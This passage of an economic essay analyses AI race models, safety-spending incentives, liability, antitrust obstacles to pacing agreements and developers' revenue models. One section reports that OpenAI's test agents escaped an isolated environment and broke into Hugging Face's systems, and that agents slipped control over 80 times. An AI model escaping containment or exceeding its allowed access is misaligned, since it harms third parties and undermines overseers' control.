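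With five firms, restraint by one achieves much less. If one firm halves its speed to about 14 per cent, the other four barely react, and the chance of disaster falls only from 29 to 26 per cent. The cautious firm ends up worse off, at −0.16*V*, though a small cut, to 25 per cent, would leave it very slightly better off. A rule that held all five to 10 per cent would turn each firm's expected loss into a gain of 0.08*V*. But someone would have to enforce the rule even if all five firms wanted it, because a firm that secretly went up to 22 per cent could expect 0.13*V*, and each would be tempted to cheat.

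The example leaves out the harm done by delay, such as patients waiting longer for a cure. Without that harm, the best common rule is always the slowest possible one, which is a reason to distrust the model as a guide to how fast to go.

### What the prize might be

In the formula, *V* could be the leading AI company's profits, the power its founders would have, or the good they expect to do with the technology. As long as the firms value winning equally, they put the same effort into speed, whichever of these they want. The race therefore explains why companies hurry, but we can't tell from it what they want.

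A company's motives may matter even less in an earlier model by one of the same researchers. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) finds that all the players settle on the same level of activity even if some value the prize more than others, so an observer could not identify an idealist by its speed. The most reckless player alone determines which levels can last.

Motives do matter if a company also cares what happens when a rival wins. In the worked example with five firms, the share of effort that goes into speed drops from 29 to about 17 per cent if each firm values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. If every firm valued the two equally, none would have any reason to race. A developer that wants only good results from AI should therefore race much less hard against companies it trusts. A mission can explain hard racing only if the company also thinks its rivals would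 use the technology badly or build it carelessly.

Even that test doesn't clearly separate idealism from financial motives. Google owns a large stake in Anthropic, so it would profit from Anthropic's success even if it cared nothing about anyone's mission. To tell the two motives apart, one would have to find a company that slows down for a rival it hasn't invested in.

### How strong the pressure is

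*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the trade-off between speed and safety. It uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set every company's research effort at the same level, chosen for their joint benefit, it would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent.

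Gan attributes the difference in risk to the contest for a commercial prize and to an externality, in that each company bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. Removing the contest first would eliminate over 90 per cent of the difference. Removing the externality first would leave less for the contest to explain, and averaging the two orders attributes 65 per cent to the contest. That average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

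These figures are weak evidence of how hard real companies race, because Gan assumed that the companies in the model would put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 69-month figure also depends on extreme restraint. In the model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so cutting research's share of it from 50 to 25 per cent delays the finish only from 18 months to about 22. By the same formula, delaying the finish to 69 months means cutting that share to about 0.06 per cent. Someone would also have to pay for computing power to grow nearly 3,000-fold in that time, and the companies' payoffs in the model include no revenue from customers.

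In this model, slowing down reduces the risk more than spending more on safety does. If every company had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety but could choose its own pace, the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent. So a company that spends generously on safety research while racing addresses the smaller part of the problem.

It is less clear whether more competitors make things worse. In Gan's model, each company races harder as the number of companies grows, provided that dividing the industry does not itself change the total danger. In Polborn's 2025 model, by contrast, a race needs at least two players to be dangerous, but additional players reduce recklessness. We can't tell from such models alone whether the world would be safer with three frontier developers or six.

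All of these models include a prize for the winner. Critics writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that AI competition has no finish line. An early leader can't easily lock others out, they say, because rivals quickly copy new techniques and few AI products become more useful as more people join. If they are right, *V* is smaller than the models assume and companies have less reason to hurry. Competition for business customers can even raise safety spending. The objection is weaker if AI soon improves itself, because a small lead might then grow into a large one. Anthropic seems to expect something like this. According to thezvi, its prospectus describes AI that helps build its successors as the core of the business plan, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

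### An experiment with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology, and in every round both companies chose between safe and unsafe development.

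A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately: 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe choice. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, which tied players shared. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

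The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. A separate test of the players' appetite for risk did not predict who would be unsafe either.

The rules may explain the first of these results. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose safely get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points. The risk of a setback is only 10 per cent even in the most dangerous group, so the unsafe choice raises that player's expected score at every level of risk.

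The opponent's last move mattered more. For a player who had chosen safely and was level in the race, the odds of choosing unsafely in the next round were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe move (a coefficient of 0.64 in a logistic regression, *p* = 0.001).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead was associated with odds of an unsafe choice about a quarter lower (−0.30, *p* = 0.048). That result is barely significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis excludes players' first-round choices (−0.24, *p* = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more inclined to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they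 caution against reading them as cause and effect.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would be without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the race models are mainly about disasters that hurt everyone. The players were individuals in a short game for small sums, with no board, customers or reputation to consider. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that people respond to a rival's recklessness by becoming reckless themselves, even if they don't especially like risk. It doesn't show whether they did so for the money or because they disliked losing, which is what we would most like to know about the companies.

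### Offers to slow down if others do

Developers and their staff describe a situation much like the one in the models. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). A month earlier, the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on AI that designs its own successors. According to Lawfare, the institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

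*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express summarises the three-step plan in Amodei's essay of 12 September. First, every frontier developer would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress. The last step would be an attempt to coordinate with China. That coordination might begin with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and could end in a full pause.

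Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea within two days. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Anthropic kept the same condition in its prospectus the next month. thezvi reads this to mean that the company will accept the evaluators on its own, but the rest has to apply across the industry.

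Whether a company's offer to pause if its rivals pause can work depends on what kind of race they are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In a single round of that game, such an offer is worthless, because the player who made it would gain by breaking it.

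But the incentives in the race may be different. A model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, includes a case called Trust, in which both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other won't. In that case, it makes sense for one side to offer to pause if the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, likewise argues that if the risk is high enough, pausing can be the best reply to a rival's pause. The worked example above rules this out because it assumes that a firm racing alone could go very slowly and be almost safe.

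In either game, the parties must be able to check on one another, which is hard. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles that Cold War treaties limited. But from outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators might partly solve this problem, which makes them the most useful part of Amodei's plan even if nobody slows down at first.

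A company's offer to slow down if everyone else does is weak evidence of its motives. A company that feared a catastrophe would make that offer, but one that wanted only profit could make it too, knowing that the condition would probably never be met and that its competitive position would be safe if it were. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) cites a group that says Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast in November as the year before. This doesn't prove bad faith, because Anthropic's condition for slowing down had not been met.

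A company's efforts to bring the condition about are better evidence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The sum is large, but it comes to about 0.3 per cent of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Anthropic chose and pays its own evaluator. Giving access to evaluators whom rivals also trusted would mean giving up more secrecy and would be stronger evidence.

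Companies can also slow down on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, though Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed such slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The five-firm example supports him, because in it rivals barely respond when one firm holds back.

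### The antitrust obstacle

American law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a pact to delay better models as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A law on joint research offers only partial protection.

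Companies that agree to limit competition for the sake of safety may not be protected by their good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence based on the claim that competition itself is harmful. That claim is close to the conclusion of the race models about AI.

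Amodei anticipated this problem, and his essay asked the government to mediate between the developers, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. The two positions are compatible, because a company can admit evaluators on its own but needs other companies to agree to a speed limit.

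On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to a "shortcut" in which collective restraint replaces each company's own responsibility, but not to a company deciding on its own to slow down for safety.

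The plaintiffs would thus leave the companies only the kind of restraint that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But they are right to be wary of rivals who agree to compete less. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative expects the proposals to create a cartel that shuts out newcomers. Showing that the companies stand to gain would not settle the matter. Members of an ordinary cartel gain by charging customers more. In the worked example, all five firms gain from a common limit because it makes a disaster less likely, which also benefits everyone else. A real agreement could both raise prices and reduce the risk of disaster. Its terms would be better evidence than the companies' motives, since a limit on training the most capable models is easier to defend than one that also covers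 prices, customers or smaller competitors.

The government showed little interest in limiting how fast companies develop AI. Within three days of Amodei's essay, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord contains no penalties and does not address the pace of development. In his model, audits can make each system safer but do not slow the race, because every company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

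## When safety pays and when it does not

If a developer had no competitors and cared only about profit, it would keep spending on making its models safe until the last dollar saved one dollar of its own expected losses. Its expected loss is the chance of an accident multiplied by what the accident would cost the company in compensation, fines, lost customers and a lower share price. Some safety spending therefore pays even for a company with no scruples, so having a safety team is weak evidence of a company's motives, though the size of the safety budget might be better evidence.

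### The spending rule

Suppose the probability of a serious accident is *k*/*s*, where *s* is spending on safety and *k* is a constant that is larger for more dangerous technology. (The formula only makes sense when *s* is larger than *k*.) Doubling the spending halves the risk, so each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If an accident costs the company *L*, its total expected cost is

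*s* + *kL*/*s*.

One more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by *kL*/*s*². Setting that equal to one dollar gives the best level of spending:

*s* = √(*kL*).

In a made-up example, *k* is $10 million and an accident does $100 billion of harm, of which the company bears only $4 billion.

| Loss that counts in the decision | Best spending | Risk of an accident | Expected harm to everyone |
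| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% | $1 billion |
| The company's own $4 billion | $200 million | 5% | $5 billion |

The company stops spending on safety at $200 million, when one more dollar would prevent $25 of expected harm but save the company only $1. Spending $1 billion would leave the company $640 million worse off overall and prevent $3.84 billion of expected harm to other people.

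Because spending rises with the square root of the loss a company bears, a company that bears a twenty-fifth of the loss spends a fifth of the right amount. A government that wants the company to double its spending has to quadruple what the company stands to lose. The formula also shows why a growing safety budget is poor evidence of growing safety. If new models are four times as dangerous, so that *k* quadruples, the company doubles its spending but the risk still doubles.

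The rule covers only the financial side of safety. In the race models, a cautious company also falls behind its rivals, which would reduce safety spending further.

### Losses that fall on other people

The $96 billion that the company ignores is an externality, because other people bear it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) separates the harm that unsafe products do to customers from the harm they do to everyone else. Customers who can judge how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, so the company earns less if it puts them at risk. If they can't judge, it has a reason to skimp even on protecting them. People who never bought the product can't push the company toward safety in this way, because they have no payment to withhold.

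Liability law is supposed to close this gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause. In an international review of AI risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it uncertain whether existing law can do this for AI. Victims may find it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, especially since companies don't publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread among the developer, the firms that build applications on its model, and the users. In the example, a company with a 1 in 25 chance of having to pay the full $100 billion would behave just like one certain to owe $4 billion.

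Even a perfect court can't collect more than a company has. The economist Steven Shavell showed in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, that people and firms who can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care and have too little reason to buy insurance. Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of harm and the company is worth $1 trillion. If its owners expected to lose the whole company, they would spend about $3.2 billion on safety and accept a 0.32 per cent risk of the accident. The full harm would justify spending $10 billion, which would reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent. This gap widens as the possible harm grows, so liability is least effective at deterring the largest disasters.

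*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophe, in the hope that insurers would insist on minimum precautions. That could help with a $100 billion accident. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and no private insurer could pay for a $10 trillion accident.

Airlines offer some evidence of how far the threat of loss encourages safety. Nancy Rose's 1990 study of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 found that lower profits went with higher accident rates, particularly at smaller carriers. The spending rule suggests one reason, since an airline close to failure has less to lose from a crash. It may also lack the cash for maintenance that would pay for itself later. Poor management could cause both low profits and accidents, so the link may not be entirely causal. But if it holds for AI, the safest developer may be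 a rich one, and a shortage of money may be a greater risk to safety than greed.

Investors seem to punish airlines for crashes that are their own fault. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that share prices fell after accidents blamed on the airline but not noticeably after other accidents. This discipline depends on a public investigator who establishes the cause of every crash. AI has no such investigator, and many of the people it harmed would not be customers who could switch to another company.

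### When customers pay for safety

The market can do more to encourage safety when an accident hurts a paying customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. In its example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice to someone cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. In the basic version, the supplier isn't liable and its own reputation doesn't suffer, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because agencies will pay more for a safer language model.

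The decisions come in four steps:

1. The supplier chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each business bargains with the supplier over a fee.
3. Each business decides how much safety training to add, using data from its own field.
4. The businesses compete for consumers.

More training lowers the cost of accidents, with diminishing returns. In the simplest case a business's cost for each unit it sells is *a* + *b*/*N*, where *N* is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot and *b* measures how much accidents cost it. If it adds any training of its own, it brings *N* up to

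*N* = √(*bA*/*λ*),

where *λ* is the price of data and *A* is how strongly the business's profit depends on its costs. This is the square-root rule again, with *A* now depending on competition.

A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. An owner of all the businesses would ignore the sales taken from rivals, because they add nothing to total profit. Separate owners count those sales as a gain, so they train on more safety data than would maximise their combined profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that if products are halfway between unrelated and identical, two competitors use about 15 per cent more safety data than a joint owner would choose, and five competitors use about 53 per cent more.

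Adding competitors doesn't always add safety. A more crowded market leaves each business with fewer sales, and a smaller business gains less from reducing the cost of accidents. Under the same assumptions, each of five competitors would want about 17 per cent less safety data than each of two.

The supplier, by contrast, invests too little in training. Its training improves every customer's chatbot at once, so it can be the most efficient place to invest. But the supplier earns a return only through its fees, and bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the customers. Suppose the supplier charges a flat subscription and gets half of the gain from each deal, and the usefulness of its general data to customers grows with the square root of the amount. As long as customers also do some training, the supplier then gathers only about a quarter of the data that would maximise everyone's combined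 profit. The customers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. Charging by the amount of text processed weakens the supplier's incentive further, because it raises the customers' running costs and so shrinks the gains that the supplier shares.

Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards never lower total investment, though strict ones might drive the supplier out of the market. Fines for accidents raise total investment by making *b* larger.

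The model covers frequent, fairly small errors that more training data predictably reduces, and it explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Its measure of welfare doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model has a single supplier except in a brief extension. It therefore explains quite well why a developer that wants only money would teach its AI not to insult a bank's customers, but it gives no reason to expect the same developer to protect people who have no dealings with the bank.

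### What developers have spent

Outsiders know little about what developers spend on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. According to the report, competition probably discourages such investment, although the damage a risky release can do to a company's reputation might matter more in the long run.

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune,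 citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power while OpenAI's total was growing fast. If capacity tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1 per cent of the total by 2026. Even so, OpenAI apparently did not keep the promise. This is unsurprising under the spending rule, because paying customers wanted the same chips immediately, whereas the benefits of controlling superhuman AI would come years later and go mostly to other people. Money is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI made the promise. The company may have hoped to attract researchers and good publicity, or Sutskever and Leike may have persuaded colleagues who meant it at the time.

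For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with half the authors was credited with half a paper.

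By that count, 16 per cent of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. Company research concentrated on work done before release, such as training models to behave as intended and testing them. A keyword search found that only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms after release, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six of those papers covered behavioural problems such as flattery and manipulation, and Strauss and colleagues found none on addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them.

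Strauss and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to commercial incentives. A company that studies the harm its product does may produce evidence for a plaintiff, so liability can discourage research even while it encourages precautions. The study's figures on accuracy also fit a commercial explanation. Companies published 24 papers on problems that paying customers notice, such as invented facts and coding errors. Universities published only 28, although they published more than twice as many papers overall. On misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customers, companies published 8 papers and universities published 53.

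The universities don't sell chatbots, yet they devoted only 6 per cent of their papers to the high-risk areas. Much of the neglect must therefore have a cause other than money, perhaps that outsiders can't get the data. Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which would lead researchers to study the model itself rather than its everyday use.

The study is a weak guide to safety investment because it counts papers, not spending. A company that stops publishing to protect its secrets looks as if it has lost interest in safety. The researchers did not collect papers from Meta's website, 92 abstracts were missing, and OpenAI's most cited paper on training models with human feedback seems to be missing from the main count. The total of 9,439 papers may also be too high. It equals the 8,261 papers in the study's table of all generative AI research plus the 1,178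 safety papers, which suggests that the safety papers were counted twice.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, gives a more direct measure of how the company divided its computing power during one week in July. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research, and 12 per cent of that used for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. Computing power is also an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains.

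Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical, 6 per cent of that went to safety, which is about $700 million a year. Under the square-root rule, a company maximises profit when it spends as much on safety as it still expects to lose from accidents. A company that cared only about profit would therefore spend this much if it expected accidents to cost it $700 million a year even after the spending. A loss of that size seems plausible for a company whose sales were running at $68 billion a year, so the spending does not prove that Anthropic cares about safety for its own sake, though it may well do so.

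Investors can't check the estimate against the company's accounts. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety research, described the returns on it as unclear, and said it competes with model development for chips, money and skilled staff. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound as much like a normal business as possible. The prospectus does report one such sacrifice. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

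*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted the field to give safety research higher priority. This is a judgement about what society needs, and a company could spend much less on safety than that while still spending the amount that is best for its shareholders.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in raised the level

According to an argument from September 2026, commercial incentives determine how much safety work a company does. If charities pay for work the company would have done anyway, the company does less of it itself. The amount changes only when the incentives change, for example after a frightening incident makes the company, its customers and governments take the risk more seriously.

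The spending rule supports part of this. If outsiders gave the company in the example $50 million worth of the safety work it was already doing, it would cut its own spending from $200 million to $150 million, and the risk would stay at 5 per cent. If outsiders instead discovered a method that made every dollar twice as effective, halving *k*, the company would cut its spending to about $141 million, but the risk would still fall to 3.5 per cent. Outside work therefore lowers the risk if it makes the company's own work more effective, but not if it only replaces that work.

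The argument's main evidence is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents running on those models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said that it learned of it from Hugging Face.

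OpenAI did more about safety afterwards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that it paused one type of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes the extra computing power needed by OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. The pause is notable because critics often say that developers give safety teams resources but won't accept delays, and here OpenAI did both.

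The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing that OpenAI watches. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this does not mean OpenAI was devoting a fifth of its chips or budget to safety, a misreading that the Superalignment promise makes more likely. If OpenAI watched half of its computing, the total would rise by a tenth. This would still be a large expense for a company that was losing money, and *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI was not passing it on to customers.

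The same report gives a second possible reason for the changes, besides the break-in. On 7 August, internal tests of Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, gave results so strong that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI might have tightened its controls because of Astra alone. Under the rule, a more dangerous model raises *k*, so the extra spending may only partly offset a greater risk.

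Not every developer reacted in the same way. Anthropic saw no need to pause. It may have been more careful to begin with, or regarded the break-in as OpenAI's problem. Anthropic's own figures could help test the argument. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the sample week to 13–20 July, just before OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. The 6 per cent is therefore an almost ideal baseline, and Anthropic has said it will publish such measurements regularly. If the argument is right, the share should have risen by the next measurement, unless the company's other research grew just as fast.

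### What the law could add

The legal consequences came later. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of states that demanded answers from the company in August. California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance. The lawsuit cannot have caused the changes OpenAI made three months earlier, though the company may well have expected legal trouble.

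The complaint makes a legal claim about externalities. It argues that people and organisations that rely on internet-connected computers should not have to "bear the cost" of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but omits or removes them during experiments. A company that followed the spending rule would do much the same, since customers use the released models and an accident during testing mainly harms strangers. There is also an innocent reason to run experiments without safeguards, since testers can't measure what a model can do if it refuses.

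OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. It had also promised to invest "significantly more" in intervening quickly when models misbehave (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

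The amount the case adds to OpenAI's expected losses depends on what a court might order. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 a violation. The total was that large because the company had sent out so many misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

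California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it operates. A court order that restricted testing could cost far more than the penalties, since it would slow OpenAI but not its rivals. The Associated Press reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to users. OpenAI may be able to afford each case, but together they increase what a profit-seeking company would expect an accident to cost.

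The European Union can impose larger fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On sales of $40 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's rate in September, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. In the invented example, a company certain to pay that much after an accident, and nothing else, would spend about $110 million on safety and accept an accident risk of about 9 per cent. The law bases the maximum on the previous year's turnover, which favours companies that are growing fast. A fine on Anthropic in 2026 could not exceed about $137 million, or 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue, which was less than the company was by then earning each day.

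The Commission may also be unable to fine a company for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on unreleased experimental models.

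## How revenue shapes products and release dates

Fines and lawsuits reach a developer only now and then, but its customers decide all the time whether to keep paying. What they pay for should therefore influence what it builds. Let *u* be how much one person uses a chatbot in a month, and *c* what each unit of use costs the developer in computing. The developer's monthly profit from that person depends on how it charges:

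- Advertising earns (*a* − *c*)*u*, where *a* is advertising income per unit of use.
- A flat subscription earns *f* − *cu*, where *f* is the fee.
- Payment by use earns (*p* − *c*)*u*, where *p* is the price per unit.

Advertising and subscriptions create different incentives, though people often treat them as the same. A developer that sells advertising gains from every extra minute of use if the ad revenue from that minute exceeds the cost of serving it. A developer that sells subscriptions loses a little on every extra minute and gains only if the user likes the product enough to renew.

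Developers that charge by use also earn more from heavier use, but their customers are usually businesses that watch their bills and can check whether a model's code runs. This should favour reliability and skill at coding. Charging by the token (a short piece of text) might also tempt a developer to make its models wordier, though customers who noticed could switch to a rival.

### Five companies and their customers

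Anthropic fits the prediction well. About $3.8 billion of its 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Its best-known products are tools for programmers and office work. But Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with attracting business customers, so the product may have shaped the revenue more than the reverse.

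OpenAI's history is harder to fit into this pattern. In *OpenAI vs. Anthropic vs. Google*, danisnewsletter counted more than 75 OpenAI product releases and interpreted them as a consumer strategy that included a web browser, shopping and social features. That strategy suited a company whose customers used ChatGPT mostly for things other than work. ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* cites OpenAI-backed research that found more than 70 per cent of ChatGPT queries were unrelated to work.

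In March 2026 consumers still provided about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Yet The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks* reports that OpenAI's executives cut back that month on what they called "side quests", closed the video app Sora and concentrated on businesses and programmers. Sora cost an estimated $15 million a day to run, a rate of about $5.5 billion a year, or more than 40 per cent of what OpenAI earned in 2025.

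Expected revenue explains OpenAI's product choices better than current revenue, which would have wrongly predicted more consumer products. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* cites an analysis of what about 120,000 companies spent on tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic received three-quarters of that spending at the start of the year and roughly half by September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that business sales had overtaken consumer sales in the third quarter. *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026) quotes him recalling that companies used to ask whether OpenAI was "really committed to the enterprise".

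Business customers seem to change suppliers faster than some of Anthropic's investors had hoped. thezvi attributes the company's weaker third quarter partly to unpopular models and to problems with data retention for its Fable model.

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and much of their AI makes money without anyone buying an AI product. Google put Gemini 3 into seven existing products on the day it released the model. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported 10 per cent more advertisements than a year earlier, at prices 14 per cent higher. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that Meta told investors AI had contributed to an 8.3 per cent rise in clicks on Facebook advertisements.

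It is still uncertain whether Muse, Meta's personal agent for schedules and shopping, will become profitable. KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people had opened accounts and about a quarter of them used it on a given day. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expected its running costs to fall more than tenfold within a year, which would make it profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale".

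The prediction works worst for xAI. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (Financial Express, 2026). But *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that SpaceX makes its AI money mainly by renting data centres to other developers, including Anthropic and Google, and much less from its own model, Grok. At the agreed $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic alone would account for about half of the division's revenue. A company that followed this revenue would treat Grok as a sideline and rent its chips to other developers. Musk may expect Grok to make money later, or he may want his own frontier model even if it never does.

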